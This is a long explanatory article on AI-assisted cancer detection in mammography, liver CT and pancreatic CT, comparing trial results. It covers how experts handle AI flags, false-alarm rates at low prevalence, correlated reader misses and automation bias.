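De Vries and colleagues take the speed of the reviews as a sign that senior readers were able and willing to override the AI. The timings would also fit readers who had stopped expecting much from its flags. Longer reviews ended in a recall more often, but difficult cases take longer, so this does not show that slower reading would have found more cancers. If each review took the midpoint of its time band, the panel spent about 12 hours in total, or roughly an hour for each cancer it found.

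The readers gave reasons for the 1,290 dismissals. In 53.6% of cases, nothing notable had changed since the earlier mammogram. In 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, in 7.0% it was calcium in a blood vessel, and in 2.6% it was a scar from earlier surgery. The readers saw no lesion in only 2.4% of cases, so they could usually see what the AI had marked and judged it harmless.

De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to tell whether the panel judged correctly. They plan to track interval cancers through the centre's ordinary audit. Some women whose AI findings the panel dismissed will develop cancer even if the panel's decisions were sound. At English rates of about three interval and six next-round cancers per 1,000 women, nearly 100 women in the study would be diagnosed by the end of the next screening round. If the AI had flagged 12.4% of women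 at random, it would have flagged about 12 of those. The audit will need to check whether the AI marked the spot where each cancer appeared, or it will count coincidences as mistakes by the panel.

With a stricter threshold, the AI would have sent 896 scans to the panel instead of 1,345, and the panel would still have seen 10 of the 11 cancers. The vendor had advised recalibrating the software before the study began, but the team lacked the time and approvals to do so. Aberdeen's high number of flags was not unusual. AuntMinnieEurope describes an evaluation of 9,547 cases at another screening unit, where AI would have recalled 13.6% of women, compared with 3.2% for human double reading with a consensus discussion.

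### One cancer in a hundred flags

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how a screening company introduced an earlier version of Mia as an additional reader at four sites in Hungary, starting in April 2021. In the main pilot, three very experienced radiologists each reviewed every case that only the AI had flagged, and one of them made the final decision. When routine use began in July 2022, a single radiologist reviewed each of these cases, and the company chose a stricter threshold to keep the workload down. Kheiron employees were among the study's authors, and follow-up lasted only two to nine months.

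The Swedish figures come from ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Its radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's result. Lunit supplied the AI and helped to fund the study, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* (Diagnostic Imaging) reports a later analysis of 54,991 of the women, which separated the consensus conference's decisions by which reader had flagged the scan. The table below compares these programmes with the German study in which Transpara was the third reader.

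| AI-only flags | Reviewed | Recalled | Cancers | Share of recalls with cancer | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, pilot | 1,024 | 22 (2.1%) | 13 | 59% | 1.3 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 23% | 0.9 |
| Sweden, ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| Aberdeen, GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Germany, Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 7% | 1.2 |

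The number of cancers found per flag (last column) hardly varies, although the share of women recalled varies eightfold. The German conferences recalled about four times the share of flagged women that conferences in Sweden or Aberdeen did, yet they found about the same number of cancers per flag. In Hungary, the share of flags that led to a recall almost doubled between the pilot and routine use, but the number of cancers per flag did not rise.

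The comparison is rough because the programmes used different software, thresholds and populations, but it suggests that the stricter panels did not miss many cancers that tests at the time would have confirmed. None of these five results includes tumours that became detectable only later.

Experts respond very differently when flags are rarer and better chosen. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues showed radiologists safety-net alerts on fewer than one scan in a hundred, and the radiologists accepted almost half of them. The Hungarian team's simulation is consistent with this. An even stricter threshold in routine use would have cut flags from 1,186 to 457 and recalls from 48 to 24, but would have missed one of the 11 cancers.

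### When nothing has changed since the last scan

Comparison with an earlier mammogram was the most common reason for dismissing a flag in Aberdeen, and it also played a large part in the losses in London. Of the 93 cancers that Warren's arbitrators overruled, 70 (75%) had images from a previous screen, compared with about half of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. The readers reported that the earlier images had changed their decision for 46 of the 70 (the share is slightly higher in the paper's discussion section). So the comparison may have led the experts to decide against a recall for about half of the overruled cancers.

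It is still a good reason in most cases, as a Norwegian review shows. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI systems on about 130,000 old mammograms. They found 252 that both systems placed in the top 5% for risk, although both original radiologists had called them normal and the woman remained free of cancer for up to six years. Two breast radiologists then reviewed the marked areas on 120 of these mammograms, chosen at random. They had earlier mammograms for comparison in 60 cases and none in the other 60.

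Norwegian readers score each scan from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends it to a consensus meeting. The reviewers gave 25 of the 60 scans a score of 2 or more without earlier images, but only 4 with them. The reviewers knew that none of these women had cancer, which probably lowered their scores, but they knew this in both cases, so it does not explain the difference.

About 70% of the marks were on calcifications alone, usually small, hazy specks of a kind that is often benign. The team also examined 120 screen-detected cancers with high AI scores. Their most common sign was a spiculated mass, a lump with lines radiating from it, which appeared on none of the cancer-free scans. An American comparison in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) found a similar weakness. AI and radiologists each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, but only 13% of the false alarms overlapped,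 and the AI's were often benign calcifications. A radiologist who can recognise these patterns and check whether they were there years ago will dismiss many of the AI's flags quickly and correctly.

The Norwegian sample contained only women who stayed healthy, so it could show how often earlier scans help experts avoid a false alarm but not how often they lead experts to miss a cancer. Warren's data show that such misses do occur. A tumour can look harmless if it has changed too little between two screens for the change to be noticed. Some of the cancers missed this way may grow slowly enough that a delay of a few years matters less, but Warren and colleagues do not report the types of the 93 cancers.

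De Vries's and Warren's teams both recommend software that takes earlier mammograms into account. Such software should remove many of the flags that experts now spend time rejecting. It might not help with the slow-growing tumours, because it could learn to dismiss spots that haven't changed, as the experts do.

### Are experts harder on the AI than on each other?

In ScreenTrustCAD, the consensus conference treated a flag very differently depending on whether it came from a colleague or from the software.

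| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Recalled | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |

The experts were three times as likely to recall a woman if a radiologist had flagged her scan as if the AI had, but the women they recalled because of the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those they recalled because of a radiologist. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI did not, the experts recalled most of the women, but only one in forty of those recalls found a cancer. When both radiologists and the AI flagged a scan, the experts recalled 82.6% of the women, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

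One of the women was 55. Both radiologists had passed her mammogram, but the AI scored it 73 out of 100. She turned out to have a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

Karin Dembrower, who led the analysis, and her colleagues conclude that radiologists rely more on each other than on the AI, and that this may hide part of the AI's benefit. A panel that applied one standard should recall women at about the same level of risk, whether a radiologist or the AI flagged them. A much higher cancer rate among women recalled after an AI flag suggests that the panel held the AI's flags to a higher standard.

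That inference has a weakness, because the two kinds of flag may differ. Radiologists dismiss obvious calcifications before flagging anything, so the findings they send to the conference are mostly ambiguous. The AI's flags could be a mixture of many harmless specks and a few convincing tumours. A fair panel would then recall few of the AI's flags and find cancer in many of those it did recall. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also suggest that the signs the AI picked up may have been subtler and harder for the experts to confirm.

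Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what happened to the women whom the panel did not recall, and the London study has that information. Its arbitrators dismissed 2,400 women whom the AI had flagged, whether or not the first reader had also flagged them, and 93 of these women (3.9%) were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. By subtraction, the arbitrators also dismissed about 1,580 women whom only the first reader had flagged, and 24 of them (1.5%) had cancer. Among women whom neither had flagged, 0.6% had cancer.

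Experts therefore missed more cancers when they dismissed AI flags than when they dismissed human ones. Leaving out the cancers that the AI had marked in the wrong place lowers the AI figure to about 2.2% and removes part of the gap. The human figure can't be corrected in the same way, so the size of the remaining difference is uncertain. The result fits Dembrower's interpretation, but it would also fit if the cancers the AI flagged were harder to see.

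In either case, arbitration discards useful information. When experts dismiss a flag, the woman receives the same normal result as a woman without one and, in England, an invitation to return in three years, although her risk of a cancer diagnosis in that time is about six times as high. Immediate recall is a poor response to a risk of 4%. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging as alternatives, which would let experts reject a flag without ignoring it entirely.

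### Overlooked lesions in the liver

Yesil's *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that used AI in a similar role on liver CT scans taken with contrast dye. Developers trained the software, LiON, on 6,443 patients. It then served as an additional reader for 10,333 patients in routine care. According to Veeva's trial registry page, *Interventional AI Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, the aim was to build real-time AI analysis into the ordinary CT workflow and measure its effect on treatment decisions as well as on accuracy.

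Radiologists working with LiON found 51 previously missed liver lesions, 15 of them malignant. That is about 1.5 extra cancers per 1,000 patients, somewhat more than in the breast programmes, although these patients were not a screening population. The findings led to 37 amended reports, and in 22 cases doctors referred the patient to a specialist team or changed the treatment.

These results show that AI can correct oversights when a radiologist can confirm the lesion after the software points to it. Yesil does not report how many alerts the radiologists rejected or how long they spent on them, so the time spent per cancer can't be compared with Aberdeen's one hour. The trial also had no comparison group and measured diagnostic accuracy, not survival.

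## Can an expert check a finding that no expert can see?

An expert cannot check such a finding by looking at the same scan again. If software flags a patient when no lesion is visible, only a different test or the passage of time can show whether the flag was right. In breast screening, MRI can work well as that test. A Swedish trial offered it to women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI scores were high, and the scans found many cancers. AI may also be able to detect pancreatic cancer more than a year before a tumour is visible, but doctors do not yet have a test that can confirm or rule out the cancer that early.

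### Overlooked tumours and invisible ones

If an AI flags a visible lesion that the first reader overlooked, as with the liver lesions that LiON found, an expert can confirm the finding by looking at the scan again. Other tumours are hard to see on one kind of scan but show up on another. A radiologist who sees nothing at the flagged spot on a CT scan without contrast dye can order a scan with dye to check.

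The hardest flags to check are those for which no scan can show a lesion. The software has found only that the fine texture of the patient's pancreas resembles that of people who later developed cancer. Mayo Clinic researchers call these cancers "visually occult" because experts find no mass even when they re-examine the scan, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*.

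### How REDMOD scores a normal-looking pancreas

Doctors diagnose more than 85% of pancreatic cancers at an advanced stage, so a reliable early warning would be valuable. The Mayo Clinic's REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection Model) is meant to provide one. Sovanlal Mukherjee's team described it in *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, published in the journal *Gut* in April 2026.

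The team collected CT scans from 219 people whose radiologists had reported nothing suspicious in the pancreas, but who received a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer 3 to 36 months later. For comparison, they used scans from 1,243 people who stayed free of the disease for at least three years. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* outlines how the software turns a scan into a score:

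1. A neural network traces the outline of the pancreas, so nobody has to draw it by hand.
2. The software calculates 968 measurements of the tissue inside the outline, such as how much the brightness varies between neighbouring points. It also takes measurements from filtered copies of the image, which separate fine detail from broad changes in brightness.
3. During training, a selection procedure kept the 40 measurements that best distinguished future cancer patients from the others without duplicating one another.
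4. Two kinds of statistical model turn the 40 measurements into a risk score. One adds them up with different weights, and the other uses a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.

Nine-tenths of the selected measurements came from the filtered images. Without the filtering, the model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, which suggests that the useful signal lies in fine texture that a radiologist would not notice.

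REDMOD scores the pancreas as a whole, so it cannot draw a box around a suspicious spot. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) explains that the researchers had no visible lesion to use as a training label. They knew which patients later had cancer, but not where on the earlier scan it might have begun.

### Twice the sensitivity, with more false alarms

The team trained REDMOD on 156 of the pre-diagnostic scans and 813 of the comparison scans, then tested it on the remaining 63 pre-diagnostic and 430 comparison scans. To provide a benchmark, two abdominal radiologists, each three years out of residency, read scans without knowing the outcomes. The figure for the radiologists' specificity comes from Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*.

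| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Sensitivity more than two years before diagnosis | 68% | 23% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |

REDMOD flagged about 46 of the 63 test patients later diagnosed with cancer, a median of 475 days before their diagnosis. The result for scans taken more than two years before diagnosis is probably based on only about 16 of these patients, because a quarter of all the study's cancer patients had scans that early.

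Part of REDMOD's lead in sensitivity comes from flagging more people. It flagged 18.9% of the healthy patients, while the radiologists flagged 7.8%. A radiologist's flag was stronger evidence of cancer than REDMOD's, because the radiologists flagged future cancer patients five times as often as healthy patients, compared with about four times as often for REDMOD.

The radiologists' results also suggest that some of these cancers were not completely invisible, although Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News that the relevant information lies "below the threshold of human visual perception". When radiologists looked at the scans again, they flagged 39% of the supposedly occult cancers and only 8% of the healthy patients. They must have noticed something, perhaps a slightly widened duct, even if there was no mass. A careful second reading might have helped the cancer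 patients they flagged, but it would not have helped the rest of the patients whom REDMOD flagged.

### One correct flag in 17, or one in 500

As in PANORAMA, cancer was much more common in the test than it would be in practice. About 13% of the test patients went on to have it, so roughly 36% of REDMOD's flags were correct, but the prevalence in high-risk families is only about 1.6%. For the general adult population, assume that 50 in every 100,000 people will have a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer within three years. If REDMOD's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, screening 100,000 people from each group would give these results:

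| | High-risk families | General population |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 1,600 | 50 |
| Correct flags (73.0% of those with cancer) | 1,170 | 36 |
| False alarms (18.9% of the others) | 18,600 | 18,900 |
| PPV | 5.9%, or one in 17 | 0.19%, or one in 520 |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in both groups because nearly everyone in each is healthy, but the number of cancers differs. In the general population, a flagged person would have a 0.19% chance of having the disease, less than half the 0.5% chance for a person from a high-risk family whom REDMOD had *cleared*. The specificity would have to be about 99.7% for even one flag in ten to be correct in the general population.

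This is why almost nobody proposes to screen everyone with such software. Tatjana Crnogorac-Jurcevic, a pathologist at Queen Mary University of London who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that general screening for pancreatic cancer would not be feasible. She would limit surveillance to groups such as those with a family history or newly developed diabetes. Goenka has a similar group in mind. He also acknowledges that nobody has tested REDMOD at real-world prevalence.

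The calculation is probably optimistic, since it assumes that accuracy measured in a retrospective case-control study will hold elsewhere. Such a study starts with people whose outcomes the researchers already know and works backwards. The comparison patients had all stayed cancer-free for years, and neither group was a random sample of the people doctors would scan. The confidence interval for specificity runs from 75.2% to 93.1%, and the low end would mean more than three times as many false alarms as the high end.

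The design also cannot show that acting on a flag would have helped anyone. According to BMJ Group, the researchers describe what REDMOD detects as stage 0 cancer. But these patients' scans had looked normal, so their doctors had no reason to do a biopsy at the time. The researchers infer from the later diagnosis that cancer was already present.

### Cancer, or something that goes with it?

A model learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, even if the difference has nothing to do with the disease, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. For example, if future cancer patients were more likely to have been scanned at a large referral hospital, a model could do well in testing by recognising that hospital's scanner. Texture measurements are especially vulnerable because scanner settings change the fine grain of an image. *From radiomics to transformers in pancreatic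 cancer detection and prognosis*, a 2026 review, warns that differences between scanners, patients and scanning methods can make pancreatic AI less accurate.

As precautions, the Mayo team used scans from several hospitals and matched the two groups by age, sex and scan date. On scans from outside the main dataset, REDMOD correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 people from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 people in a public collection. If it had only learned to recognise one hospital's equipment, it might have wrongly flagged many more of these people. But none of them had cancer, so these figures do not show that REDMOD can find cancers at other hospitals.

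Differences between the patients are harder to rule out. Despite the matching, the future cancer patients averaged 69 years old and the others 64. The pancreas tends to shrink and become fattier with age, and both changes affect its texture. Diabetes could also separate the groups, because it can be both a risk factor for pancreatic cancer and an early effect of it.

Two of the study's results would fit either explanation. When the team ran REDMOD on two scans of the same patient taken some months apart, it gave the same answer 90% to 92% of the time. A lasting trait such as a fatty pancreas would also produce this stability, which the researchers see as a strength. Sensitivity was 75% in each of the two years before diagnosis and 68% earlier than that. A growing tumour should become easier to detect as diagnosis approaches, so a rate this flat may mean the model partly measures long-term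 risk.

Other research suggests that CT scans contain signs of long-term risk. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* used measurements of the pancreas and its main duct to predict cancer over periods of up to a decade. Goenka argues that the cancer begins to develop 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, which would blur the distinction between risk and early disease. The distinction still matters to patients because those at raised risk need monitoring, while those with cancer need treatment.

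The Mayo group's results have also worsened as its tests have grown. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* reports an AUROC of 0.98 for an earlier model, tested on 155 people who later developed cancer and 265 others. MDedge reports 0.91 for the group's next model, and REDMOD's figure is 0.82. The three models work differently, so the decline does not prove that the first ones relied on shortcuts, but it is a reason to expect a further drop when doctors use the software on new patients.

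The planned trial should help. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* describes AI-PACED, in which researchers will follow people with newly developed diabetes through repeated CT scans and measure false alarms as well as cancers. Because all participants would have recently diagnosed diabetes, REDMOD could not do well just by recognising the effects of diabetes on the pancreas.

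### 1,400 alerts in Ningbo

PANDA (pancreatic cancer detection with artificial intelligence), developed by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, also finds tumours that radiologists struggle to see. But doctors can check most of its findings because of how the developers trained it. They used patients who had CT scans both with and without dye. The tumours were visible on the scans with dye, and software copied their marked outlines onto the same patients' dye-free scans (The Decoder, *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear*). PANDA then learned to find the tumours on the dye-free scans alone.

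Each tumour in PANDA's training data was one that a scan with dye could show, so the same kind of scan is a natural way to check a new patient whom PANDA flags. REDMOD's training labels came from diagnoses made months or years after the original scans, so no other scan from the same week could have confirmed them.

Doctors at the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University began using PANDA in a clinical trial in November 2024. *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a New York Times article, reported in January 2026 that PANDA had analysed more than 180,000 chest or abdominal CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. It flagged about 1,400 patients. Specialists decided that only about 300 needed follow-up, according to R&D World, and the hospital found about two dozen pancreatic cancers.

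| Step | Number | Share with pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Scans analysed | 180,000 | 0.013%, or one in 7,500 |
| Patients flagged by PANDA | 1,400 | 1.7%, or one in 58 |
| Patients judged to need follow-up | 300 | 8%, or one in 12 or 13 |

The specialists dismissed nearly four-fifths of the flags, and the remaining ones were almost five times as likely to be correct as the flags before review. Without this review, about 1,100 more people would have faced further tests. PANDA also looks for cysts and other growths in the pancreas, so some of the 300 patients without cancer may still have benefited from follow-up. Nobody has reported what happened to the 1,100 people dismissed. Some of them could have a cancer that has not yet been found, as happened with dismissed flags in Warren's study of London arbitrators.

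PANDA raised far more false alarms in Ningbo than its earlier results implied. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, reports that its specificity was 99.9% in a study of stored scans from 20,530 consecutive patients. At that rate, 180,000 scans would produce about 180 false alarms, one-sixth of the number the specialists dismissed. The hospital may have used a different version or threshold, or the two counts may rest on different definitions of a false alarm.

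The benefit to patients is also uncertain. The Globe and Mail adds that 14 of the cancers were at an early stage and that 20 were ductal adenocarcinomas, the most common and deadliest type. All the patients had come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, and several had scans that raised no concern until PANDA flagged them. The newspaper gives no exact number, so it is unclear how many of the two dozen cancers the hospital would have found anyway. Zhu Kelei, head of the hospital's pancreatic department, said that AI had certainly saved these patients' lives. That may be true for some of them, but the trial had no comparison group and so cannot show it.

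The yield may also have fallen over time. Caixin Global's *AI Boosts Early Detection Rate for a Particularly Deadly Cancer* (2025) reported seven early-stage cases among the first 30,000 or so people, so the next 150,000 scans would have added only about seven more. With numbers this small, the apparent drop could be due to chance or a change in the definition of "early-stage".

A much larger trial in the same province could answer some of these questions. BiotechHunter's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model* lists a trial of a newer version, PANDA Plus, that plans to enrol one million people and finish on October 31, 2026. Radiologists see the software's result alongside the scan before writing the final report. According to MedPath's *Pancreatic Cancer Screening AI Model*, the researchers will compare diagnosis with and without PANDA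 Plus, including the stage of the cancers, whether surgeons can remove them and how long patients survive. They will also follow people with negative reports, which would reveal missed cancers.

The trial has not yet published results. The October review found no study showing that any AI for pancreatic imaging leads to earlier-stage diagnosis, more operations or longer survival.

### MRI after a normal mammogram

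The best evidence that a different test can resolve AI flags that a second look cannot comes from breast screening. In ScreenTrustMRI, researchers at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm offered MRI scans to women whose mammograms had high AI scores, rather than asking radiologists to re-read the mammograms. The scans use a contrast dye that collects in tumours and can reveal cancers that dense tissue hides on a mammogram.

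The AI, AISmartDensity, averages three scores. The first estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer in the next five years, the second how easily her tissue could hide a tumour, and the third whether the image contains signs of cancer. A high average can therefore mean that a normal mammogram is less reassuring for this woman than for most. In 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI found, the score for risk or for hidden tumours was higher than the score for signs of cancer.

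*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) gives the final figures. The AI scored the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal results and rated 4,555 (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, and the researchers randomly assigned about half to an MRI.

The trial's interim report, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, shows what happened to the 559 women who had the scan:

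| Step | Women | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Had an MRI | 559 | 6.4% |
| Had a suspicious finding on the MRI | 95 | 38% |
| Had a biopsy | 71 | 51% |
| Had cancer | 36 | |

About one in 16 of the scanned women had cancer, close to the one in 17 that REDMOD might achieve in high-risk families. But in Stockholm, the follow-up test separated most of the women with cancer from those without it. Of the 36 cancers, 31 were at least partly invasive, and the median size was 13 mm. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, selected women for MRI by breast density alone and found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, about a quarter of the Stockholm rate.

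*The Lancet* published the final results on November 30, 2026. They cover "early detection failures" (interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers in the lymph nodes) over 27 months. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a rate of 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. Among women with low AI scores, who were not part of the randomised comparison, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000.

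These rates correspond to about three women in the MRI group and 17 in the other. If MRI made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven in only about one in 400 trials. The size of the effect is much less certain. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 40% to 95% fewer failures.

The definition of failure may also make MRI look better than it is. About a quarter of the cancers that the extra scans found measured 17 mm or more, and three had reached the lymph nodes. Counting these as failures would bring the total above three, so the final count apparently leaves out large tumours that the MRI itself found. Interval cancers are a fairer measure, and they account for most of the difference. The MRI group had 19.4 fewer per 1,000 women, compared with a reduction of 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE.

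The Stockholm trial neither shows that women live longer nor rules out overdiagnosis. In November 2026, AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* described a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers in high-risk women than mammography did, but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer. That study did not use AI to choose the women, so it does not contradict the Stockholm trial's result, but it is a reason to wait for longer follow-up.

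A programme that gave every high-scoring woman an MRI would need about 760 scans for every 10,000 women with normal mammograms. At the trial's detection rate, those scans would find 49 cancers, about as many as Swedish mammography screening finds in 10,000 women. But only a third of the women invited to the trial agreed to take part, and 16% of those assigned to an MRI did not have one. If an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram, as the researchers assume, each cancer would cost about as much to find as in ordinary screening.

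AISmartDensity is still a research tool, not approved for clinical use, and its developers trained it only on images from Hologic machines. In hindsight, some of the mammograms showed faint suspicious signs. The team plans a reader study to test whether radiologists could have caught these cancers by re-reading the high-scoring mammograms, an approach that would be far cheaper than MRI. The National Cancer Institute lists a trial at the University of California, San Francisco, that is also offering MRI to women whom an AI rates as high-risk.

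### What to tell a patient whose flag nobody can confirm

A doctor can explain a high AISmartDensity score fairly simply. The mammogram looks normal, but about one in 16 women with such a score turned out to have a cancer that the mammogram did not show. An MRI would probably find such a cancer. In the trial, most women had the MRI within three months.

A REDMOD flag is harder to explain, because a normal follow-up test may not mean that the patient is healthy. Goenka suggests closer surveillance, molecular imaging or endoscopic ultrasound with tissue sampling. In endoscopic ultrasound, a doctor passes a probe through the patient's mouth into the stomach to view the pancreas up close, and can guide a needle into a suspicious spot. If no spot is visible, the doctor has to guess where to put the needle. Nearly two-thirds of the tumours in the REDMOD study were in the head of the pancreas, so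 even the best guess, the head, would be wrong more than a third of the time. A normal sample would therefore be weak evidence that the patient doesn't have cancer.

Suppose REDMOD flags someone from a high-risk family, whose chance of cancer is then about one in 17, and an endoscopic ultrasound shows nothing. The patient's risk falls to about one in 33 if the ultrasound can find half of all cancers at this stage, but stays at about one in 17 if it can't find any. Until researchers measure how many cancers the test finds at this stage, the doctor cannot give an all-clear. Mammography programmes have agreed steps for resolving a borderline finding, but Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that nobody has yet defined the equivalent for the pancreas.

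Running REDMOD again on a new scan would not settle whether a flag is a false alarm either, because its results are so stable that a false alarm would usually recur. If healthy people's results are as consistent as those in the study, about three-quarters of false alarms would recur on the next scan. A second flag therefore adds little new evidence, though it may feel like confirmation to the patient and the doctor.

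A test that relies on something other than the image would add more. Crnogorac-Jurcevic's group is developing a urine test for pancreatic cancer that she thinks could complement AI. Suppose a test of this kind caught 80% of cancers, gave a false alarm in 10% of healthy people, and made errors that were independent of REDMOD's. Among flagged people from high-risk families, a positive result would raise the chance of cancer from 6% to about 33%, high enough to justify much more intensive investigation. In the general population, it would raise the chance from 0.19% to only about 1.5%.

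Without such a test, doctors usually keep monitoring the patient. Three annual CT scans for everyone REDMOD flagged would mean about 50 scans for each person with cancer in high-risk families, and about 1,600 in the general population. Each scan adds radiation, prolongs the worry, and may reveal an unrelated abnormality that leads to more tests. Needle sampling can cause bleeding or inflammation of the pancreas.

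Even a good follow-up test leaves some people with an unresolved finding. In ScreenTrustMRI, 24 of the 95 women with a suspicious MRI finding had no biopsy, because doctors could not find the spot again on ultrasound or, in one case, during an attempted MRI-guided biopsy. The protocol called for further MRI scans at 6, 12 and 24 months, which two of the women declined. A patient with an unexplained pancreatic flag should also have a follow-up schedule with an end date.

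In an editorial on the Mayo group's earlier work, described by Health Imaging, Rosenthal and Schawkat suggest using AI on routine scans to identify people whose risk is high enough for regular screening. A flag would then be a risk factor, like a family history, and a doctor could explain it without implying that the patient has a hidden tumour. But for someone with no other risk factors, a REDMOD flag would mean about a one in 500 chance of cancer, which is too low to justify an endoscopy or years of repeat scans. Hospitals should not run the software on such patients' scans until it raises far fewer false alarms.

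## Is a radiologist who sees the AI's answer still an independent check?

Radiologists who see the AI's answer are only partly an independent check. They tend to repeat the AI's mistakes, so they catch fewer of them than they would reading alone. They also reject much AI advice that is correct. Experienced readers make both errors, and measures that reduce one can make the other worse.

### When two readers miss the same cancers

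Two readers find more cancers than one only if they miss different ones. Suppose each misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, the second reader will catch four-fifths of the cancers the first missed, and only 4% of all cancers will get past both. If they always miss the same cancers, 20% will get past both, the same as with one reader.

Most pairs fall between these extremes. The chance that both readers miss a cancer is

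m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the readers' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both readers miss exactly the same cancers. If both miss rates are 20%, the square root is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of cancers that both readers miss from 4% to 12%.

| Correlation of misses | Cancers that both readers miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
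|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A less accurate second reader can be more useful than a better one if their misses are less correlated with the first reader's. If the first reader misses 20% of cancers and the second misses 30%, but their misses are unrelated, both miss only 6% of cancers. With a second reader who misses 20% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reader's, both miss 12%.

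Radiologists who work separately still tend to miss the same cancers, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. AI can complement a radiologist because its weaknesses are different. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that people often err because they are tired or distracted, while software makes mistakes when data are unfamiliar or context is missing. This is probably why Transpara and one radiologist did so well together in the Dutch study.

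This advantage shrinks if the radiologist's judgement follows the AI's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers on the mammograms of 220 women, with the first reader's marks on the screen. The first reader was sometimes an AI system and sometimes another radiologist. In 368 readings of a breast with cancer, the first reader missed the cancer 52 times, the second missed it 45 times, and both missed it 32 times. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed it about six times. The correlation between their misses was about 0.6. Some of this must be because some tumours were hard to see, and some may be because the first reader's marks influenced the second reader. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, because no second reader worked without the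 marks.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement would have been better. The best-known test of it in mammography is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard American scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

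| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice. Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so each gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm from wrong advice. A radiologist could also choose the wrong category without changing what happened to the patient, and few clinics would keep an AI system that was wrong on 30% of scans.

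A newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial AI system with ten NHS screening readers who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged the mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with the AI's marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in July 2026, for a test set of 60 cases. On the 14 cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI.

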